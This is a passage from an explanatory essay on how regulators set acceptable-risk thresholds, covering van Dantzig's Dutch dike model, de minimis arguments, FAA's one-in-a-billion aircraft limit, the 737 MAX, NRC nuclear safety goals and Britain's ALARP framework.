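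Averages are also a poor guide when there are few cases. Over ten years, the plant has a 35% chance of no accident and a 26% chance of two or more. A country with hundreds of such plants could budget for regular losses, but the town next to this one can't spread the losses from an accident over decades. The formula also doesn't account for who benefits and who suffers the loss.

The formula gives this plant a reasonable-looking threshold of 1 in a million a year only if $L$ is raised to $10^{15}$ dollars, several times the yearly output of the world economy. A regulator who demands 1 in a million is clearly not calculating a break-even point.

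Laplace applied the same kind of reasoning to courts in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He thought a court should convict when guilt is so probable that citizens have less to fear from the court's mistakes than from the crimes an acquittal would encourage the defendant or others to commit. Kaplan's formula expresses the same comparison through $k$, the ratio of the harm of a wrongful conviction to that of a wrongful acquittal. The resulting limit on the probability of innocence is close to $B/L$. Because a conviction does good only if it is correct, the condition becomes $pL \leq (1-p)B$ and the limit becomes $B/(B+L)$. With the chemical plant's figures, that is 1/11 instead of 1/10.

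Neither man could calculate $k$. To use Laplace's rule, a court has to decide how many burglaries are as bad as one innocent person's execution, and it can't work that out from crime statistics. The rule looks factual because officials can count the crimes that acquitted people go on to commit.

### The best height for a dike

A better method is to ask whether each increase in safety is worth its cost. The Dutch government had to consider this after a storm surge in February 1953 broke the country's dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But in 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder had shown that very high tides at Hook of Holland became steadily rarer with height but had no visible maximum, which meant that no affordable dike could rule out a flood.

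The Delta Committee, which the government set up after the disaster, enlisted the mathematician David van Dantzig. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked for the height at which the cost of the dikes plus the expected cost of future floods is lowest. In his simplest model, $p_0$ is the present yearly probability that the sea overtops the dikes. Raising them by $X$ metres reduces it to $p_0 e^{-\alpha X}$, where $\alpha$ describes how quickly high tides become rarer. The work costs a fixed sum $I_0$ plus $c$ per metre, and a flood destroys goods worth $V$. If $r$ is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth, the total cost is

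$$I_0 + cX + \frac{p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{r}$$

The last term is the sum that the country would have to invest today to pay for all future floods on average. The total is lowest when one more metre of dike would cost exactly as much as it saved, which gives

$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha p_0 V}{rc} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p^* = \frac{rc}{\alpha V}$$

Here $p^*$ is the best flood probability. It falls as the land becomes more valuable and rises as dikes become more expensive.

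A textbook page, TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, gives the committee's figures for South Holland. A flood would destroy goods worth 24.2 billion guilders, raising the dikes cost 40.1 million guilders per metre, $r$ was 1.5% and $1/\alpha$ was 0.33 metres. This makes $p^*$ about 1 in 125,000 a year and the best height 5.83 metres above the Dutch reference level (close to sea level). One can check the result by adding a centimetre. At the optimum, the sum needed to cover future floods is about 13.2 million guilders. An extra centimetre reduces this by about 3%, or 400,000 guilders, which is also what the centimetre costs.

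Van Dantzig knew that many of his inputs were rough guesses. The land was sinking relative to the sea at perhaps 0.7 metres a century, and nobody could predict growth or interest rates for that long. The most pessimistic reasonable value for every input gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, but he thought this combination too gloomy and settled on roughly 6 metres. With the textbook's value of $\alpha$, the 73-centimetre difference changes the flood probability by a factor of nine. The calculation therefore narrows down the height of a dike much better than the probability of a flood.

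The value judgements enter through $V$ and $r$. Van Dantzig did not want to put a price on human lives. He considered using what the state already spent to save lives elsewhere, for example at railway crossings, but those sums varied enormously. He also tried simply doubling $V$. By the figures for the 1953 flood, this would value each life lost at around a million guilders, which he thought was far beyond any acceptable norm. Any sum that did seem acceptable would barely raise the dikes. He finally proposed multiplying $V$ by some factor to cover lives and social disruption, and left "the responsible authorities" to choose it. He added that part of their decision was already hidden in the scientists' choice of uncertain inputs.

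He had doubts about $r$ too, since it was hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment. He also questioned whether to use an average, because a country doesn't face enough comparable disasters for the losses to even out. He used one mainly to keep the analysis simple.

The economist Carel Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, later called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig returned the dikes to the same flood probability after each round of work, but if the land behind them grows more valuable, the same probability means larger expected losses. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009), a summary by the Dutch planning bureau CPB, explains that the best policy may instead keep the expected yearly loss within fixed limits, which requires the flood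 probability to fall over time. So even someone who accepts all of van Dantzig's values should not expect the acceptable probability to stay the same.

### The figure the Dutch adopted

The Delta Committee recommended building for a water level of 5 metres at Hook of Holland, which it expected the sea to exceed with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. It did not adopt Van Dantzig's figure of 1 in 125,000. Voorendt (2015) points out in *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* that the two figures apply to different events. Van Dantzig's was the probability of a flood that destroys everything, while the committee's was the probability that the water rises above the design level, which it thought a dike could often survive. The committee also rejected Van Dantzig's method of allowing for lives lost, reasoning that the calculation already assumed the greatest possible damage.

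In van Dantzig's model, the lower dikes saved about 33 million guilders in construction but added about 148 million to the sum needed to cover future floods. The gap would be smaller if the committee was right that high water often does little damage, but nobody could say how much smaller, because the committee could not calculate how often a dike would fail.

*How High is High Enough?* (Kruizinga and Lewis, 2018), a history based on the committee's minutes, shows that the members had other reasons. The figure of 5 metres appears in the minutes for April 1953, two months before the committee brought in van Dantzig. Members worried about how much taxpayers would be willing to pay. One of them, the engineer Pierre de Blocq van Kuffeler, said that the Dutch would never build dikes of 7.5 metres, however good the scientific case, because they did not believe such a height was necessary.

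Van Dantzig's formula allows a flood probability a hundred times as high for land worth a hundredth as much. Some members rejected the premise behind this because they thought people in a small village had a right to the same protection as people in Rotterdam. Measuring tides or property values could not have settled this disagreement.

De Blocq van Kuffeler privately called the choice of defences a subjective question that experts could not conclusively answer, and said the people affected should decide once properly informed. The committee did not properly inform them. According to Kruizinga and Lewis, it agreed to leave its disputes over method out of its reports, partly because it feared that uncertainty would delay the work. A Labour member of parliament then said that "science had spoken", and parliament approved a value judgement, mistaking it for a scientific result.

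TU Delft reports that Dutch river dikes designed for a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,250 often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100, because the soil in or under them could give way before the water reached that level. Engineers had expected dikes to fail less often than the water exceeded its design level. Since 2017, Dutch standards have limited the probability of flooding itself.

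### Risks that people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from the risks society had already accepted. Buffon had used a single risk, but Starr compared deaths with benefits across many activities, such as driving, flying, hunting and generating electricity. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the two for each activity through trial, error and correction. His best-known finding was that, for a similar benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times higher from activities they choose than from those imposed on them.

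This method avoids putting a price on life, since people's behaviour is supposed to reveal it. But it assumes that the existing balance is a good one. Workers may take a dangerous job because they don't know about the danger or have no other work. Starr himself warned that authorities or dogma can influence what the public accepts. A risk may also be common only because nobody has yet found a cheap way to reduce it, which is no reason to permit it in a new machine.

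The method can also give odd results when someone applies one technology's number to another. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used this as a yardstick for nuclear power. Suppose a reactor accident would kill 10,000 people. Four expected deaths a year would then allow each reactor one such accident in 2,500 years. With 400 reactors running, the world could expect an accident about every six years. The expected number of deaths would be no higher than with conventional stations, but it is hard to believe that people who put up with those stations have agreed to such accidents.

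The record is useful evidence of what people will tolerate. If they consistently demand more protection from imposed risks, a regulator who ignores this will probably set a threshold that they reject. But to conclude that people ought to tolerate a risk, the regulator would have to show that they knew about it, had alternatives and bargained on fair terms, and death rates don't include that information.

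### Ignoring very small risks

Buffon and Borel both tried to find a probability so low that people should treat it as zero. Regulators and risk analysts call a risk this low *de minimis*, or negligible. Such a cut-off would provide a threshold without anyone having to compare benefits and losses. There is a good practical case for one, because nobody has time to study every possible accident, and examining trivial dangers leaves less time for serious ones.

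But the practical case for ignoring small risks, that it saves the effort of analysing them, doesn't support a fixed probability. Suppose a proper analysis costs $c$, and the accident has probability $p$ and would cause a loss of $L$. Even if the analysis led to a free and complete cure, it would save at most the expected loss, $pL$, so an analyst can reasonably ignore the risk when $p < c/L$. If the analysis costs 10,000 dollars, the cut-off is 1 in a million for an accident that would cost 10 billion dollars, and 1 in 100 for one that would cost 1 million. Once someone has calculated the probability, ignoring the risk no longer saves that effort.

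Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a cut-off has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide, because following it can require ignoring even the sure death of a person. Suppose a factory's waste is certain to kill exactly one of the 2 million people in a city, and each of them is equally likely to be the victim, so each person's risk is 1 in 2 million. A regulator who ignores every risk below 1 in a million would ignore a death that is certain to happen.

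An analyst can also divide a large risk into small ones by describing the causes in more detail. A boiler with a 1 in 100 chance of exploding looks dangerous, but the analyst could list 20,000 separate ways for it to explode, each with a probability of about 1 in 2 million. If the cut-off is higher than that and applies to each item on the list, the analyst would disregard the entire risk.

Applying the cut-off to the total risk works for the boiler, but someone still has to decide which risks to add together. The total could cover one boiler, all the boilers in a factory, or everything that might kill a given person this year. If it includes enough risks, it will exceed any low cut-off, and the analyst cannot ignore any of them. Calculating such a total also requires more information than anyone has. In a later paper, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson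 and Lundgren (2022) argue that problems arise whether people apply the principle to single risks or to all of them together.

Even a single small risk can matter when avoiding it requires no sacrifice. In another of their examples, an analyst ranks playground paints by health risk. Two of the paints are identical except that one has a 1 in 10 million chance of poisoning a child. An analyst who treats that chance as zero must rank them equally. But the paint without that risk is never worse and might be better, so anyone free to choose should prefer it.

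Aven and Seif defend the principle as "meaningful and useful" in practice. One possible repair is to ignore a small risk only if strong knowledge supports the estimate. This is sensible because many estimates of tiny probabilities come from doubtful models. But it doesn't help with the factory, where everyone knows the probabilities exactly. A cut-off is best understood as a rule for saving effort, and before using one, a regulator should check how many people and how many similar risks it covers.

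### Scientists and value judgements

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, such as that a technology is safe. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that its probability is high enough. How high it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

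Rudner also pointed out that statisticians customarily allowed a 5%, 1% or 0.3% chance of error without any firm theoretical reason for these levels. He wondered what probability the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had demanded before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson, that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to the people who use it. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. If a bad batch would do 100,000 times as much harm to children as a good batch would do good, the rule $B/(B+L)$ permits a contamination probability of about 1 in 100,000.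 If the ratio for monkeys is only 100, it permits about 1 in 100. A batch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination is therefore good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so the laboratory can't serve both users by declaring it "safe".

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 1 in 10,000 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 1 in 10,000, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He conceded that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

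The dispute matters less for certification than it might seem, because a regulator has to approve or refuse a particular use of a particular machine and can't just report a probability. Rudner's argument therefore applies to the regulator, whether or not it applies to scientists in general. Jeffrey's advice suits the engineers who provide the evidence. Levy and Perl divide the work similarly, and compare $\delta$ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die in accidents at legal speeds.

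The division is never perfectly clean, however. Engineers must choose a confidence level, decide which past data are relevant and pick a model for events they have never observed. A cautious engineer and a bold one can therefore report very different probabilities for the same machine, as van Dantzig's two dike heights show. Reporting a range and stating the assumptions would help, but the regulator would still have to decide how cautious to be, and Rudner thought that decision required a value judgement.

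### Accepting options rather than risks

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), objected to the search for a universal number on different grounds. They argued that people accept options rather than risks. Each option combines a risk with benefits, costs and other consequences, and whether it is acceptable depends on the alternatives.

Imagine a ventilator that fails fatally once in 10,000 uses. Half of the patients who need it would die without it. The ventilator is clearly acceptable, and a hospital that banned it for missing a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would lose thousands of patients for each fatal failure it avoided. But if another firm sold a ventilator at the same price that failed once in a million uses, the first would no longer be acceptable, even though its failure probability hadn't changed.

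This is a strong objection to a single number for every technology. It also shows that $B$ in $B/L$ should be the benefit compared with the best alternative, so the threshold changes whenever someone invents a better one. For the chemical plant, $B$ would be much less than the full billion dollars a year if a safer plant could make the same products at nearly the same cost.

The objection to a fixed threshold is weaker when the threshold covers only a narrow class of products. Two designs for the same aircraft part have similar benefits and similar alternatives, so a shared threshold may give nearly the same answers as a full comparison, with far less work. It also gives officials fewer chances to favour a friend than comparing all the options in every case would, which is the advantage Bernoulli wanted. However, the threshold goes out of date, and someone has to notice when it does.

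### The people exposed

Choosing an option by comparing total benefits and losses may still treat some people badly. Suppose the chemical plant's benefits go mainly to shareholders in another city, while all the danger falls on 1,000 neighbours. The total benefit may far exceed the total expected loss, but the neighbours can reasonably ask why this should matter to them. The shareholders could afford to compensate them, but the calculation gives the same result whether or not they do.

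The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore rejects simply weighing total risks against total benefits. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. An absolute right would make social life impossible, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, so he accepts exposing a person to a risk if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept some danger from cars because they also benefit from ambulances, deliveries and their own journeys, but the plant's neighbours may get nothing comparable in return.

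A certifier can reduce the harm to a hazardous plant's neighbours by requiring a lower failure probability, but that can't by itself make the arrangement fair. Jobs, compensation, a share in the profits, or a rule that spreads such plants across rich and poor districts might make it fair. Neighbours who already live with the danger from three plants have a stronger claim against a fourth, even if it is the safest of the four.

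Hansson's criterion doesn't produce a number either, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a system of risk-taking is equitable and how much advantage is enough. But it does give a reason to limit the risk to the most exposed person, as HSE did, instead of looking only at the total risk. Otherwise a large enough benefit to everyone else could justify almost any danger to the few people who live beside the plant.

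## How aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

Regulators needed thresholds long before anyone had agreed on how to derive them. The officials who chose the numbers for airliners and nuclear power stations mostly based them on how safe existing machines were, or on other risks people already faced. Where those comparisons left gaps, they used round numbers, some of which are still in use more than fifty years later.

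### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the systems of large airliners, such as hydraulics and autopilots, under a rule known as 25.1309. The rule says that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour comes from the guidance that accompanies the rule. The latest version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figure to the British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned in three steps:

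1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour.
2. Hazards in the aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, so a severe accident caused by systems should be rarer than $10^{-7}$ per hour.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 system failure conditions that would be catastrophic, so each may have a hundredth of the total.

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

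A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which combination of faults causes it.

Only the first input is close to a measurement. *AMJ 25.1309*, an earlier European version of the guidance, bases it on historical evidence, but one per million is plainly rounded, and Concorde had no record of its own yet. The 10% was a rough estimate. The 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. The British officials had found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every hazard, and giving each failure condition an equal share let an engineer check each one separately.

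The derivation also depends on the value judgement that the systems of a new aircraft should cause accidents no more often than those of aircraft already in service. *AMJ 25.1309* calls this reasonable. It probably is, but it relies on Starr's assumption that a risk people have got used to is acceptable.

If the third step had assumed 1,000 failure conditions instead of 100, the limit would be $10^{-10}$, and with 20 it would be $5 \times 10^{-9}$. This matters when regulators apply the limit to other machines. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply $10^{-9}$ to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. But the 100 conditions are an assumption about a typical large aircraft, and an air taxi may have far fewer. EASA might still want the stricter figure to protect people on the ground,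 but that reason would be separate from the original calculation.

The FAA describes an extremely improbable failure as one it does not expect to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of a type. If a manufacturer builds 2,000 airliners and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 150 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour then has about a 14% chance of occurring at least once, so the description and the number roughly agree. But if the aircraft had 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about 15 catastrophic accidents on average. The limit therefore works well only if most conditions stay far below it.

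The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. It adds that the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The safety record is good evidence for the whole procedure, which includes design rules and engineering judgement as well as numbers, but much weaker evidence for the $10^{-9}$ limit in particular, because no test programme could measure such a low rate and nobody knows whether a limit of $10^{-8}$ would have led to more accidents.

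### The severity ladder

The figure of $10^{-9}$ applies only to the worst failures. The FAA grades failure conditions by their effects and allows milder ones to happen more often.

| Class | Typical effect | Term | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | $10^{-3}$ |
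| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ |

Each severity category above minor has a permitted probability 100 times lower than the category below it. This makes some sense in terms of expected deaths. If each occurs at its maximum permitted rate, a hazardous failure that kills one person and a catastrophic one that kills 100 both cause an expected $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour. But there is no category above catastrophic, so an airliner with 500 people on board has the same limit as one with 50.

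The limits are also approximate, because failure rates for individual parts are rarely known precisely. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" $10^{-9}$ and may accept up to three times that figure.

A manufacturer begins by listing the aircraft's functions and asking what would happen if each one stopped working or worked at the wrong moment. The answer sets the severity class, which determines the probability limit, how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse the system, and how carefully it must develop the software.

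The rule also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophic failure. Several failures count as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. This requirement matters because multiplying probabilities easily produces tiny numbers. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps that each fail once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about $10^{-9}$. But if one failure in 100 comes from a shared cause, such as a broken power cable, the chance is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 300 times higher.

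### Hidden faults and the 2024 revision

The limits apply to an average over the life of the whole fleet, so a design can meet them even if some flights are very dangerous. Suppose a backup valve has failed unnoticed on one aircraft in a million, and the main valve fails once in 1,000 hours. The average probability of losing both is $10^{-9}$ per hour, which meets the limit. But on an aircraft with a failed backup, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 every hour.

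The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule revision that took effect in September 2024, addresses these latent failures, which give no sign when they occur. The FAA acknowledged that its previous rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures as far as practical. Where one remains, and a single further failure would be catastrophic, they must normally keep the probability that the latent failure is present to 1 in 1,000 or less. They must also keep the probability of the second failure to about $10^{-5}$ per hour.

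The product of the two probabilities must still be no more than $10^{-9}$ per hour. The FAA explains that if the hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the second failure must occur no more often than about $10^{-6}$ per hour. If the second failure occurs at $10^{-5}$ per hour, the chance of the hidden fault being present can be at most 1 in 10,000. The valves in the example would now fail certification because the main valve breaks down 100 times too often.

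The revision also brought American practice closer to Europe's without changing the probability limits. The FAA added the hazardous class, which European guidance already had, and adopted criteria for latent failures similar to those EASA had introduced in January 2020.

### Software and pilots

The calculated probabilities cover only what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" hazards, mainly parts that break at random, and leave out software mistakes. A simple device can be tested in every possible state, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems. For those systems, it asks manufacturers to follow a development process whose rigour depends on how severe a failure could be.

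Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the American organisation RTCA. It has five levels, from A for software whose errors could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Suppose a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At level C, testers must run every instruction at least once. At level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can by itself change whether the warning sounds. Level A also requires more checks by people who did not do the work being checked.

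DO-178C does not assign a failure probability to software at any level. This is a more honest approach than that of IEC 61508, which lets manufacturers claim a number based on the methods they used. But it means a calculated failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a flight-control system may leave out errors in its software.

The calculation also leaves out pilot error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the required action does not overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will carry it out successfully. This assumption can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a fault occurs at $10^{-5}$ per hour and the pilots must correct it to avoid a crash. If they fail once in 100 times, the probability of a crash is $10^{-7}$ per hour, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, they could fail at most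 once in 10,000 times.

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which includes guidance on cockpit design, allows manufacturers to assume that the crew is qualified and trained on the equipment. But it also says that regulators sometimes accepted designs known to cause errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that this was often inappropriate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

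Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air gave a false reading to a program called MCAS, which then repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. It had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several alarms at once.

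Classing the fatal failure as major rather than catastrophic removed most of the protection that the rules provide. The limit for a major failure is $10^{-5}$ per hour. The $10^{-9}$ threshold for catastrophic failures may have been sound, but it was not applied, and neither was the ban on catastrophic single failures. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, however dependable. The software did what its specification required, so testing it against the specification could not have revealed the mistake.

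The US Congress responded with a law on aircraft certification in 2020. Following that law, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 that puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and it told manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew reacted late or did nothing. This is an improvement because it exposes the assumption about pilots' responses to criticism. But the severity class still depends on a judgement about how people will act under stress, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

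### The American nuclear goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its main safety goals on a comparison with other risks. It held workshops in 1981 and public meetings in 1982, followed by a two-year evaluation, according to the NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001). Industry bodies, including the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company, also made proposals, according to a history by the NRC. The commission approved its final policy in June 1986. The policy's central aim was that nuclear power should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1986).

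The NRC expressed this aim as two numerical objectives. For an average person near a nuclear power station, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the station should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Converting these percentages into absolute figures requires the background risks. In the 1980s, an American's yearly chance of dying was about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer. The goals therefore become

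$$0.001 \times 5 \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ a year for prompt death}$$

$$0.001 \times 2 \times 10^{-3} = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ a year for fatal cancer}$$

The first figure applies to people within about a mile of the station and the second to those within ten miles.

The comparison makes the goals easy to explain, since a neighbour can see that the reactor would add very little to the dangers of ordinary life. But it doesn't show why the share should be 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01%. It also covers one power station at a time. If 100 hazardous plants surrounded the same town and each added 0.1%, the residents' risk would rise by 10%.

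Another difficulty is that the background risk can change. If drug overdoses doubled the rate of accidental death, a literal reading of the goal would let a reactor kill twice as many of its neighbours, even though the reactor and its benefits were the same. Regulators have avoided this by not updating the figures. The absolute figures still in use come from American risks in the 1980s, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a comparison of safety limits in many fields. This keeps the threshold steady but gradually turns it from a comparison into a fixed number.

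According to the NRC, the policy mainly influenced how officials decided whether to require improvements at existing plants. It was never a regulation, so a plant did not break the law by missing the goals.

### Limits on core damage

An analyst who wants to check a goal of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths a year has to model not only the reactor but also the wind, how many people live nearby and how quickly they leave. Regulators therefore use limits on two earlier events, core damage and a large release. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. A large release means that a lot of radioactive material then escapes from the containment building. The American working limits are $10^{-4}$ a year for core damage and $10^{-5}$ a year for a large release, so the building should prevent a large release in at least nine out of ten cases of core damage.

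Dividing the goals by the working limits shows how deadly an accident could be without exceeding the goals. If a large release happens at most once in 100,000 years, it could have up to a 5% chance of promptly killing an average neighbour without raising the risk above $5 \times 10^{-7}$ a year. If core damage happens at most once in 10,000 years, it could have up to a 2% chance of giving that person a fatal cancer without raising the risk above $2 \times 10^{-6}$ a year. Whether a power station within the working limits also meets the goals therefore depends on assumptions about evacuation and radiation doses.

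Practice soon moved beyond the 1986 policy. NRC (1999) records a staff proposal to align the policy with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how to use risk calculations when an owner wants to change a licensed plant.

Other countries have adopted stricter figures. The table lists those Zamalloa-Chion compiled, with help from a language model, from a report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. INSAG is a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency.

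| Country or body | Core damage, per year | Large release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Canada, INSAG | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Finland | $10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| France, Russia | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ |

The figures for a large release differ by a factor of 100, but countries define a large release differently, and some of the figures are targets for new reactors rather than limits for old ones. The difference therefore doesn't mean that French reactors are 100 times safer than American ones.

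### The record of core damage

A core-damage frequency of $10^{-4}$ a year is high enough to compare with experience, unlike a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three major accidents have badly damaged reactor cores, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the rate is one in 4,000 reactor-years if we count damaged reactors instead of accidents. Including earlier partial meltdowns in small or experimental reactors would raise the rate further.

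Both rates are higher than 1 in 10,000, but three accidents are too few for a precise estimate. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 reactor-years. The record is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100,000.

This doesn't prove that new reactors will miss the stricter limit, because most of the experience comes from older designs and operators made many changes after each accident. But Fukushima gives a reason to distrust calculated frequencies. The tsunami was higher than the plant's designers had planned for, and it disabled the backup power for several reactors at once. A calculation that leaves out such a wave, or underestimates its probability, can make a dangerous plant look safe.

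The number of accidents these limits allow also depends on how many reactors are running. With 400 reactors, a rate of $10^{-4}$ per reactor per year would produce one core-damage accident every 25 years on average, while a rate of $10^{-5}$ would produce one every 250 years. Anyone who thinks another Fukushima every generation would be intolerable can't accept the American figure of $10^{-4}$ for a fleet of this size.

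American regulators have also had to consider how such limits apply to new kinds of reactor. The idea of core damage is clear for a reactor with solid fuel rods, but it makes little sense for one whose fuel is already liquid. In October 2024, the NRC proposed new licensing rules, known as Part 53, that would cover many different designs. An earlier draft had written the 0.1% goals into the rules, but the proposed version asked each applicant to suggest measures of overall risk for the NRC to approve. This suits unfamiliar designs better, but it lets developers help choose the standard for their own reactors. Bernoulli wanted to prevent judges from choosing standards case by case in this way. In May 2025, a presidential order told the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole by November 2026.

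### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive combined limits on an individual's risk of death with a duty to keep reducing that risk. It first published this framework in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station asked for one. An activity must normally stop or become safer if the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year for workers or 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. Between those limits and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million a year, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

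HSE chose the limits by comparison. A risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers ordinarily accepted in the more dangerous industries. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower, since people living nearby do not choose the danger or earn a wage from it. The resulting 1 in 10,000 was also close to the average risk of dying on British roads at the time. HSE thought a risk of 1 in a million did not make people change their ordinary behaviour. Buffon and Borel used much the same reasoning.

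The nuclear industry still uses such figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites British nuclear guidance from 2020 that sets the same two limits per plant-year for members of the public.

British nuclear guidance resembles aviation's in allowing more severe consequences for rarer faults. Zamalloa-Chion lists its limits on the radiation dose that a fault may cause outside the site. For faults more frequent than once in 1,000 years, the limit is 1 millisievert, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. It rises to 10 millisieverts for faults that occur between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and to 100 for rarer ones. The long-term objective is much lower, at 0.01 millisieverts in every case.

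### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP determines how much of that improvement an operator has to make. The idea comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 British court case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible". An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

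Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of being killed by it. A new safety system would halve the risk, preventing an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.3 over 30 years. If the regulator values the prevention of a death at £2 million, the benefit is £600,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a system that costs £1 million. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to install it, because a cost less than twice the benefit would hardly count as grossly disproportionate. If the system cost £60 million, or 100 times the benefit, the operator could almost certainly refuse. The answer is less clear between these figures, because the court did not say how many times larger than the benefit a cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate.

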